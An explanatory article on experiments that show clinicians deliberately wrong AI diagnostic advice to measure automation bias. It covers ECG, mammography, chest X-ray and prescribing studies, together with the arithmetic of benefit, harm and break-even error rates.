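# Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice

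## How an experiment with planted AI errors works

Hospitals and screening programmes use software that reads medical data and suggests an answer to the clinician. Some programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram, some print a diagnosis above an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and some are chatbots built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing model behind ChatGPT. All of them make mistakes. The usual safeguard is the clinician, who can reject the suggestion and is responsible for the decision. Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers have tested this safeguard by showing clinicians patient cases with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, and recording what the clinicians decide.

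A planted error is an AI suggestion that the experimenters deliberately made wrong without telling the clinician which one it is, whereas a natural error is a real model's own mistake. Researchers use planted errors to study automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Psychologists had earlier studied this bias in students doing simulated aviation tasks. Researchers mostly want to know how far clinicians' accuracy falls when the advice is wrong, whether expertise protects against this, and whether an explanation from the AI helps clinicians notice the error. They use either vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written or illustrated cases instead of treating patients, or reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images.

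### Two early experiments

This kind of experiment predates modern AI. ECG machines have long printed their own interpretation next to the trace. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs with and without this interpretation, and scored them against cardiologists' findings. A correct interpretation raised the share of findings that residents read correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. A wrong one lowered it from 56.7% to 48.3%, though chance could still account for that drop (p = 0.13). The effect of wrong interpretations was much clearer in how often residents agreed with the computer's mistake, which was 67.7% of the time when they could see it and 34.6% when they could not. Since they made the same mistake unprompted about a third of the time, agreement with wrong advice is not always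 a sign of automation bias. In later ECG work, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also found that a single correct proposal raised accuracy and a single incorrect one substantially reduced it.

In a British mammography trial, 50 film readers read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with and once without computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that places prompts on suspicious areas of the image. On average the prompts made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, wanted to know how often a reader misses a cancer that the software has also missed, but the trial included only about 16 such cases. So they put together a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. These were real errors by the program, but the set contained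 an unnaturally high proportion of them. The team made the new set resemble the old ones and did not tell the 20 readers how much worse the tool would do on it. The readers recalled 52% of the cancers for further tests, compared with 76% in the earlier trial with prompts.

Readers may have recalled only 52% because the software influenced them, or because the cancers it missed were simply hard to see. The team therefore showed the same films without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the cancers. The gap was widest for the nine cancers on films where the software had placed no prompts. Readers with the software recalled 21% of these, compared with 46% for readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding them narrowed the overall gap to 61% with the software and 73% without it, but the difference remained statistically significant.

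One weakness of this comparison is that Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly (81% against 90%) and cleared somewhat more of the normal cases. Neither difference was significant, but both would be expected if that group was less inclined to recall anyone, with or without prompts. The result is still good evidence that missing prompts mislead readers, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how much.

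### Why plant the errors

Planting removes two difficulties, rare errors and untypical cases. Rarity is a bigger problem than it looks, because only some of a model's mistakes are informative. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a reader study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from an LLM that made natural errors. The physicians gave 736 answers, and 521 were right before they saw the LLM's answer. The LLM then gave a wrong answer in only 48 of those 521 cases, and a better model would have done so in even fewer. The study's estimate that physicians kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when the LLM was wrong rests on those 48 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

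A model's natural errors also tend to fall on hard cases, such as poor images and unusual presentations, where clinicians make mistakes too. Clinicians' low scores on these cases could therefore reflect both the bad advice and the difficulty of the case. An experimenter who plants errors can put them on any case, including ordinary ones, and can show the same case with right advice to one clinician and wrong advice to another.

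Planting errors lets researchers control the type and rate of error but makes the experiment less realistic. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes this trade-off, though it tested planted errors on AI agents instead of clinicians. An invented mistake may be one that no actual model would make. It may also be easier to spot than a natural one if it is planted in a straightforward case that contradicts it, and then the experiment understates the danger.

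### Building the experiment

In one such experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system that could raise alerts about dangerous prescriptions.

These experiments need cases with a known answer. If experts could reasonably disagree about a case, the "wrong" advice might only be a minority opinion, and a clinician who followed it would not have made a mistake. For images, a biopsy or a clear later screening can supply the answer. Lyell and colleagues wrote their scenarios with help from doctors and pharmacists. They put exactly one dangerous prescription in each scenario and chose other drugs that were plainly safe.

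Experimenters then prepare the advice, either by altering a real model's output or by writing the suggestions themselves. The simulated system had a correct version, which raised an alert only for the dangerous drug, and an incorrect version, which gave no alert for the dangerous drug and raised a false one for a safe drug. Other teams make a model wrong in a consistent way, as Jabbour and colleagues later did with a biased model for patients with respiratory failure.

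The experimenters then fix the share of wrong advice, usually far above what would be tolerated in a product. Each student got three scenarios with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none, so half of the alerts were wrong. In a later mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A high share yields more data per participant, which matters when the participants are busy specialists, but it also makes them more likely to realize that the errors are planted.

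What researchers tell participants about the system is part of the experimental treatment. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference. Any automation bias that remains after such a warning is stronger evidence of over-reliance. The description also misled the students about the error rate, so the team debriefed them afterwards. The design requires some concealment, because telling clinicians that half of the advice is wrong would change what the experiment tests.

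The team randomized which kind of alert went with each scenario for each participant, and in what order, so that an unusually hard scenario would appear under every condition and favour none. The study by Alberdi and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

Finally, researchers score the clinicians' responses, and whether they find an effect can depend on which outcome they score. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read an ECG either with a wrong computer interpretation or with none, and then chose a treatment. The two groups' readings did not differ, but 30% of the residents who saw the wrong interpretation recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

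Scoring also has to distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out, as readers of the unprompted mammograms did. A faulty tool can cause both errors in the same patient, as the incorrect alerts could.

### Three comparisons

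Researchers can compare wrong advice with correct advice, wrong advice with no advice, or each clinician's answers before and after the advice. These comparisons measure different things, and a good deal of confusion about the size of automation bias comes from mistaking one for another.

Comparing wrong advice with correct advice is the easiest design to run, because every participant gets advice throughout. It shows that the advice influences clinicians, but not how much harm the wrong advice did. Suppose clinicians' accuracy on the cases with no AI advice shown (the unaided baseline) is *u*, correct advice raises it by *g* percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by *h*. Accuracy is then *u* + *g* in one condition and *u* − *h* in the other, so the difference between them is *g* + *h*, the benefit of correct advice plus the harm of wrong advice. Even if wrong advice did no harm, the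 comparison would still show a gap of *g* points.

The prescribing study tested students with correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts, so the benefit of correct alerts can be separated from the harm of incorrect ones. Students missed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, 49.1% with no alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. The gap between correct and incorrect alerts was therefore 69.5 points. Of these, 40.8 points (59%) were omission errors that correct alerts prevented, and the other 28.7 were errors that incorrect alerts caused.

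Comparing wrong advice with an unaided baseline isolates *h*, the quantity most readers have in mind when they hear that AI misleads doctors. This requires extra participants or extra readings, and many experiments omit it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes findings from trials that lack the necessary comparator as no more than a "signal" to be confirmed by better designs. That seems right for claims about the size of the harm, but a comparison without the unaided baseline is enough to show that clinicians respond to wrong advice at all.

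In a before-and-after comparison, each clinician serves as their own baseline. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback; among students it fell by 9.6. The design also lets researchers count improved and worsened answers separately, which an average hides. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues improved from 70.8% to 82.6% overall, the net result of 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. Of those 23 changes, 17 followed wrong advice. In the other six, a number obtained by subtracting the published counts, a physician abandoned a right answer that the LLM had also given. People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, and without a control group, some of those changes will be counted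 as effects of the AI.

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice also works much better for studying commission errors than omission errors, because they have already searched the whole image without help. If the danger of an AI that flags nothing is that people search less carefully, this procedure removes the danger before the measurement starts.

### Measuring reliance

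Before-and-after data allow two further measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from work by Schemmer and colleagues published in 2023. Adoption of correct advice is how often the clinician switched to the AI's answer in cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice is how often the clinician kept the right answer in cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong. Papers often call these measures relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Both should be as close to 100% as possible. Neither means much alone, because a clinician who accepts all the AI's advice scores 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, while one who ignores it all scores the reverse.

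*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of the subject, finds limited consensus on these measures. Its table of terms gives three names to a person who is wrong, receives correct advice and stays wrong: under-reliance, incorrect self-reliance and detrimental self-reliance. Readers can compare percentages from different papers only after checking the denominators.

Suppose clinicians get 75% of cases right unaided and change their answers only in the ways described here. They give 1,000 first answers and then see correct advice. They correct 50 of the 250 wrong answers, so adoption is 20% and accuracy rises to 80%. They give another 1,000 first answers and then see wrong advice. They abandon 200 of the 750 right answers, so resistance is 73% and accuracy falls to 55%. The gain from correct advice, *g*, is 5 points, and the loss from wrong advice, *h*, is 20 points. A paper that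 compared only the two kinds of advice would report a gap of 25 points.

More generally, *g* is adoption times the share of answers that were initially wrong, and *h* is the share of initially right answers that were abandoned times the share of all answers that were initially right. For a specialist with 90% unaided accuracy and the same adoption and resistance as above, *g* falls to 2 points and *h* rises to 24. The difference comes entirely from the specialist's higher unaided accuracy, which leaves more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

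### How much error a useful tool can afford

None of these figures settles whether clinicians are better off with the tool, because that depends on how often it is wrong. If a share *e* of its advice is wrong, the average effect on accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*g* − *eh*

which equals *g* − *e*(*g* + *h*) and is zero when

*e* = *g* / (*g* + *h*).

With *g* = 5 and *h* = 20, the break-even error share is 5/25, or 20%. A tool that is wrong in 10% of cases raises average accuracy by 2.5 points, and one that is wrong in 30% lowers it by 2.5. If experimenters made half of the advice wrong, average accuracy would drop by 7.5 points, but that drop would reflect their choice of *e* more than the quality of any product. The useful results of a planted-error experiment are therefore the separate values of *g* and *h*. For the specialist with 90% unaided accuracy, the break-even share is under 8%.

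The result also depends on which errors are counted. For the dangerous drugs in the prescribing study, *g* was 40.8 and *h* was 28.7, so alerts could be wrong 59% of the time before students did worse than with no alerts. That threshold is far too high because it leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld after false alerts. Students wrongly withheld safe drugs in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% with incorrect alerts. If a withheld safe drug counts the same as a missed dangerous one, the break-even share drops to about 33%. The two errors are seldom equally bad, and the patients who gain from a tool need not be the ones it harms. Alberdi and colleagues make this trade-off central to a later handbook chapter on computer aids in radiology.

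The calculation assumes that *g* and *h* stay the same whatever *e* is, which there is reason to doubt. Clinicians who meet an error every few cases may start to check everything, which would lower *h*, and perhaps to disregard good advice as well, which would lower *g*. Clinicians who have not seen an error for months may stop checking, and then each error does more harm than it did in the experiment. Alberdi and colleagues suspected something like this in their readers, who knew the software from the earlier trial as a sensitive tool and may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, the break-even share from an experiment full of planted errors is too high for a tool that errs only occasionally, and an experiment would have to vary *e* to measure the difference.

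## Chest X-rays with wrong advice from an AI or a colleague

The chest X-ray is the most common radiological examination in the world. Radiologists read chest X-rays, but so do physicians in emergency and internal medicine, who often have to act on one at night or at the weekend before a radiologist has seen it. Researchers can therefore show the same image and the same planted error to two groups of doctors who read chest X-rays at work but have very different amounts of training in it.

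Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada each read eight chest X-ray cases online. Each case included a short patient history, an X-ray that they could enlarge and adjust in an image viewer, and advice giving findings and a main diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random for each participant. To make the wrong diagnoses believable, the team wrote findings to support them and asked six other radiologists to check that they were plausible.

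### The same advice under two labels

Human experts, not an AI, wrote all the advice in this experiment, and the team varied only what it told the physicians about the source. Some read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a "well-trained" deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The team described both as performing on a par with experts in the field. Each physician saw only one label, because someone who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their opinion of AI.

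The labels address an ambiguity in most research on automation bias. Clinicians who follow a computer's wrong suggestion may be deferring to the computer in particular, or they may accept plausible advice from anyone. Researchers cannot tell which from an experiment that uses only AI advice.

Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI. After each case, the physicians used a seven-point scale to say how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The radiologists' average rating was about half a point lower for CHEST-AI than for Dr. Johnson. Among the other physicians, the difference was 0.2 points, which chance could explain.

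The radiologists were 40.1 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were 37.5 points less accurate. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, or to the size of that gap, in either group, even though it had affected the radiologists' ratings. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or that the radiologists gave the ratings they thought they ought to give.

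The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the label, though. The radiologists made 276 decisions with wrong advice. If these were split about evenly between the two labels, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points. But the data rule out a large difference, in which radiologists accept the computer's errors and catch most of a colleague's, or the reverse.

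In a more recent experiment, reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 written cases, 11 of them with wrong advice. They too trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). This happened even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right, which few clinicians do in practice. In both experiments, clinicians seem to have had some sense that the advice was poor but often followed it anyway. If that holds more widely, a hospital that surveys its staff on how much they trust a tool will learn little about how many of its mistakes they would accept.

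### How many errors got through

Gaube and colleagues asked each physician whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the physician agreed with right advice. They also counted it as correct if the physician rejected wrong advice, even if the physician's alternative diagnosis was also wrong. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well physicians distinguished right advice from wrong, and may overstate how often those given wrong advice reached the right diagnosis.

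Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times they received it, and another 28% accepted it both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times and 42% accepted it both times. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who always accepted it "susceptible", and many of them were among the doctors with relatively high overall accuracy.

Each physician met only two errors, so chance alone would produce nearly the same shares even if the doctors in each group were equally critical. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, a quarter would catch both and a quarter would catch neither, which is close to what happened. If the other physicians each had a 38% chance, 14% would catch both and 38% neither. None of the traits that the team measured, including years of experience and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible. To find out whether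 some doctors are consistently easier to mislead, researchers would have to show each of them many more errors.

The shares are more useful for comparing the two groups. Every physician received wrong advice twice, so the shares imply that radiologists accepted 50% of it and the other physicians 62%. Adding the published gaps in accuracy then gives the rate at which each group accepted correct advice.

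| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 40 points | 38 points |

Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, even though the two groups had similar accuracy gaps. The other physicians accepted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, and their gap would have been larger if they had not also rejected a quarter of the right advice. The quality ratings fit this reading, since radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice and the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists still missed half of the errors.

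The team deliberately included abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, such as behind the heart and at the very top of the lung. On these cases, the difference in readers' performance between right and wrong advice was especially large. Unfortunately, these are also the cases where a doctor has most to gain from a second opinion.

### Arrows on the image

Doctors may accept bad advice partly because they cannot see the basis for it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment with the same eight cases and the same two labels. Half of the images had arrows marking the area the diagnosis was based on, and this time all the advice was correct. The participants were 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. The team dropped two cases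 from the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault had removed its arrows.

Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. With both arrows and the AI label, these physicians reached 86.8%, close to the accuracy of 88.0% among radiologists who had no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 percentage points from the arrows was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

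The paper's title credits the benefit to the less specialized physicians, the only group for whom the experiment demonstrated one. The evidence that radiologists benefit less is weak. Their gain of 3.4 points was not far below the other physicians' 5.7, and the team's statistical model did not test whether the arrows helped one group more than the other. The team also recruited fewer than the planned 128 participants per group. Radiologists were already right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them too.

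A bigger limitation is that the experiment included no wrong advice, so physicians were right whenever they agreed with it. The arrows may have helped them find the abnormality and confirm it for themselves, in which case arrows should also help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis, because the arrow would point at healthy lung. Or the arrows may simply have made the advice more convincing, in which case they would lead doctors to accept more errors. Both effects would produce the same gain in this experiment.

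The labels also had different effects in the two experiments. In 2021, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings but did not affect accuracy. Ratings did not differ by label in 2023, but accuracy was higher with the AI label when the two groups were combined, although the difference was not significant in either group separately. Gaube and colleagues suspect that the planted errors in the first experiment lowered participants' opinion of the AI, since earlier research had found people less willing to forgive a machine's mistake than a person's. They compared both samples' ratings of correct advice without arrows. The average rating with the AI label was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while the average with the human label was 5.28 in the first and 5.26 in the second.

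This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a few visible errors lower doctors' opinion of an AI's good advice too. But the second sample answered two years after the first, and doctors' experience of AI may have changed by then. The label also affected different outcomes in the two experiments, so neither gives much reason to think that doctors reliably prefer advice from an AI or from a colleague.

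### Boxes against typical cases

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment that combined explanations with wrong advice. Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, led the work. They used the cases and advice from Gaube's first experiment, again with two wrong diagnoses out of eight. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine.

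The advice came from a simulated assistant named ChestAId, which gave each physician one of two kinds of explanation. The local explanation, which concerned the image at hand, was a box around the suspicious area. The global explanation, which concerned how the AI works in general, showed the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Physicians first looked at the X-ray on its own and opened the advice when they were ready. They could then accept, modify or reject it.

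When the advice was right, physicians reached 92.8% accuracy with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. The difference is statistically clear only for right advice. Physicians made only 429 decisions with wrong advice, so the difference there has a margin of error of about eight points. Compared with global explanations, local ones may therefore lower accuracy by around ten points when the AI is wrong, or they may raise it a little.

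For a tool of reasonable quality, the boxes still look like a better choice than typical cases. They added 7.5 points when the advice was right and took away 2.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures they are better unless at least three-quarters of the advice is wrong. Even if the true loss were ten points, the tool would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time before typical cases became preferable.

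Prinster and Mahmood's team was more worried about speed. It measured "simple trust", a score that is high when a physician quickly agrees with the advice. Physicians scored higher with boxes than with typical cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. RSNA describes the measure as roughly "reliance without verification", and the concern is that a box makes physicians stop checking. It may, but a single box also takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice with boxes and about 23 with typical cases. Because they mostly agreed with the advice even when it was wrong, any time saved would raise the score. Quick agreement is a warning sign of careless agreement, but the score can't distinguish between them.

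The type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses, so they seem not to have noticed any effect it had on them.

ChestAId also stated its confidence in each diagnosis, between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, the less specialized physicians did better with boxes than with typical cases only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists did so only if it was low. Perhaps a box shown with high confidence persuades the less specialized physicians, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical case shown with low confidence. But this pattern emerged only after the team had divided the data by type of explanation, confidence and expertise at once, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

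Physicians did much worse with these planted errors than Gaube's participants had done. They were right in 25% of the cases with wrong advice, even though they had looked at the X-ray before seeing the advice. The two groups together in 2021 were right in 44%. The scoring probably explains a good part of the difference, because physicians now had to give the correct diagnosis, whereas in 2021 they only had to reject the wrong one. Other possible reasons are that three-quarters of the new participants were still residents and that all of them saw an explanation with the advice.

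Accuracy again varied widely around the average, depending on the error. When the AI mistook a pneumonia for congestion of the lung's blood vessels, physicians still gave the right diagnosis in 24 of 45 cases. When it mistook a broken rib for a nodule, they did so in only 8 of 58. But the broken rib was hard to see, since even physicians who received the correct suggestion agreed on a fracture only about half the time. Without unaided readings for comparison, we can't tell how much of the low score came from the wrong advice.

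### An experiment with an unaided baseline

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did collect unaided readings, but from only six radiologists, all of them co-authors of the paper. The team hid the study's true purpose from them until the end and excluded one who had partly seen through the cover story, so the results come from five readers.

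Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan. Half of the images showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each image carried the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud. A member of the team had chosen these results, which were identical in all three sessions, but the radiologists believed that they were testing a different AI program each time. The results were wrong for 12 of the 90 images. Four images with cancer were marked "Normal", and eight without cancer were marked "Abnormal".

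The sessions differed in how the AI results were presented. In one, the radiologists were told that the results would stay in the patient's record, and in another that the team would delete them. In the last session, the results again stayed in the record, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image with an "Abnormal" result. The table gives the radiologists' errors on the 12 images with wrong results. A false negative is a cancer for which the radiologist did not recommend a scan, and a false positive is a scan recommended for a patient without cancer.

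| Session | False negatives (4 images) | False positives (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Even without AI, the radiologists were cautious and recommended a scan for about half of the eight patients who did not need one. Wrong results increased both false negatives and false positives in every session, although the increase in false positives with boxes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). When results were kept and no box was shown, the harm from wrong advice, *h*, was about 30 points for cancers and 35 points for cancer-free images. Correct results made the radiologists more accurate.

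The true harm is probably somewhat smaller than the measured harm. Bernstein and colleagues explain in their supplement that they wanted to show that AI could mislead radiologists who would otherwise have been right, so they chose the images for the wrong results from those the group had read more accurately in the session without AI. They then used that same session as the baseline. Some of those accurate readings must have been luck, so the radiologists would presumably have made a few more mistakes if they had read the images unaided a second time. Luck may explain part of the rise in missed cancers from 3% to between 21% and 33%, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

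Bernstein and colleagues predicted that radiologists would follow the AI more when its results were kept in the record than when they were deleted, because a radiologist who overrules a recorded AI result and turns out to be wrong leaves evidence for a lawsuit. False positives were higher with kept results (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). False negatives were also higher, but not significantly. The motive is plausible, and it would presumably be stronger in a hospital than in an experiment where nobody could sue. But five radiologists reading eight images make only 40 decisions per session, so the difference in false positives comes to about two decisions. The idea should be properly tested before a hospital changes how it stores AI results.

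The box seemed to reduce missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). This is odd because the AI had called those images normal, and boxes appeared only with abnormal results. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other images and left them more attention for the unmarked ones. The order of the sessions may also explain the result. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time and had already worked through two sessions with AI results. With 20 decisions per session, the improvement amounts to two or three cancers.

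### Expertise, explanations and the missing baseline

The other three experiments had no unaided baseline. Gaube and colleagues left it out because they considered checking a diagnosis a different task from making one. That is a good reason when the aim is to compare two labels or two kinds of advice. But without a baseline, the 40-point gap among radiologists in 2021 combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice (*g* + *h*), and we can't tell how much each contributed.

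Whether expertise protected those radiologists depends on how accurate each group would have been without advice. Suppose that radiologists would have been right in 85% of the cases and the other physicians in 60%. These baselines are invented, but not absurd. Wrong advice would then have lowered the radiologists' accuracy by about 35 points, to 50%, and the other physicians' by about 22 points, to 38%. Right advice would have raised accuracy by 5 points for the radiologists and 15 for the others. The radiologists would have caught more of the errors but still lost more accuracy because of them. Any tool that was wrong more than about one time in eight would make them less accurate overall, whereas the other physicians would still break even with a tool that was wrong about two times in five.

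So there is good evidence that experts accept less wrong advice than non-experts, but it is unproven that wrong advice does them less harm. Bernstein and colleagues had the baseline needed to compare the harm but tested only radiologists. The wider literature is not much clearer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found overall that experts may gain less from AI advice than non-experts, though some results were mixed.

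The evidence on explanations is limited in a different way, because only Bernstein and colleagues compared wrong advice with marks on the image against wrong advice without them. That comparison is needed to tell whether the marks help doctors catch errors. Gaube's second experiment had no wrong advice, and in Prinster and Mahmood's all the advice came with an explanation. In Bernstein's study, on the eight images where a box surrounded harmless tissue, false positives were slightly less common with the box than without it, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

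The experiments suggest that marks on the image make physicians readier to accept right advice, and that physicians agree faster when shown a box than when shown a typical case. None of them gives good evidence that marks help anyone reject wrong advice. The review of 45 studies likewise found that explanations raised clinicians' trust and could do so even when the recommendation was incorrect. In radiology, the reason may be that arrows and boxes, like the heatmaps other teams have tested, show where the AI's diagnosis comes from but give no grounds for it. A doctor who sees a box around a shadow on a rib still has to decide whether the shadow is a nodule. Written reasoning from an LLM is supposed to provide the missing grounds.

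## Mammograms with wrong suspicion grades

A radiologist who reads a mammogram usually grades how suspicious it looks instead of naming a disease. The grades come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), and each one has a recommended next step.

| Grade | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | A harmless finding | Routine screening |
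| 3 | Probably harmless | Repeat imaging after about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

The other two grades, 0 for an incomplete examination and 6 for a cancer already confirmed by biopsy, matter little here.

Experimenters can easily introduce an error into a grade by displaying the wrong number, and they know exactly how far off it is and in which direction. But some one-step errors can matter much more to the patient than others. A woman whose grade is changed from 4 to 5 has a biopsy either way, but if it is changed from 4 to 3, the biopsy may come six months late.

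### Five months and eleven years of practice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 11 of the radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, another 11 for 13 months, and the five very experienced readers for almost 11 years.

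| Readers | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI suggested the right grade, the beginners did almost as well as the specialists. When it suggested a wrong one, the specialists were right more than twice as often as the beginners but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the specialists.

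Experience helped radiologists reject wrong grades. It is less certain that it reduced the harm, because nobody graded the mammograms without AI, as the team acknowledges. With wrong grades from the AI, the very experienced readers were right on 45.5% of mammograms and the inexperienced on 19.8%, a gap of 25.7 points. The harm was smaller for the very experienced only if the gap would have been narrower than that without AI. For example, if they would have graded 80% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the inexperienced would have had to manage more than 54%. The inexperienced may not have been that good after five months of practice, and they rated their own grading skill at a median of two out of ten.

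The same beginners rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten. They had reason to follow it, since it had been right on all of the first ten mammograms and they had little confidence in their own grades. Some may not have had a firm judgment of their own to override. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the team's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, such errors send healthy women for extra imaging and biopsies.

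The 12 mammograms with wrong grades may also have been harder than the other 28, which could explain part of the gap. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader's own results with right and wrong suggestions, but that comparison controls only for differences between readers. The 12 mammograms would have to be extremely hard to explain the whole gap, since a reader who picked one of the five grades at random would be right 20% of the time, about as often as the beginners were. The direction of the errors is a better way to separate the effect of difficulty from the influence of the suggestions.

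### Errors that follow the suggestion

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, also involving Dratsch. In it, 92 radiologists graded each breast in 15 mammograms online. Of the 30 suggested grades, eight were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one grade and the other two by two grades. The radiologists had to press a button to see the suggestions, and did so for 84% of the mammograms.

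The clinicians were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. With one clear exception, their average error on each breast matched the AI's error in direction and size. Their errors were largest on the two breasts where the AI was off by two grades, once too high and once too low. Hard images would cause more errors, but those errors would be unlikely to follow the grades that the experimenters had chosen.

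Radiologists who did not open the suggestions graded 61% of the breasts correctly, which provides a rough unaided baseline. At face value, right suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 33, so the tool would reduce overall accuracy if more than about a third of its grades were wrong. However, the radiologists chose when to skip the suggestions, so the 61% may reflect easier images or more confident readers.

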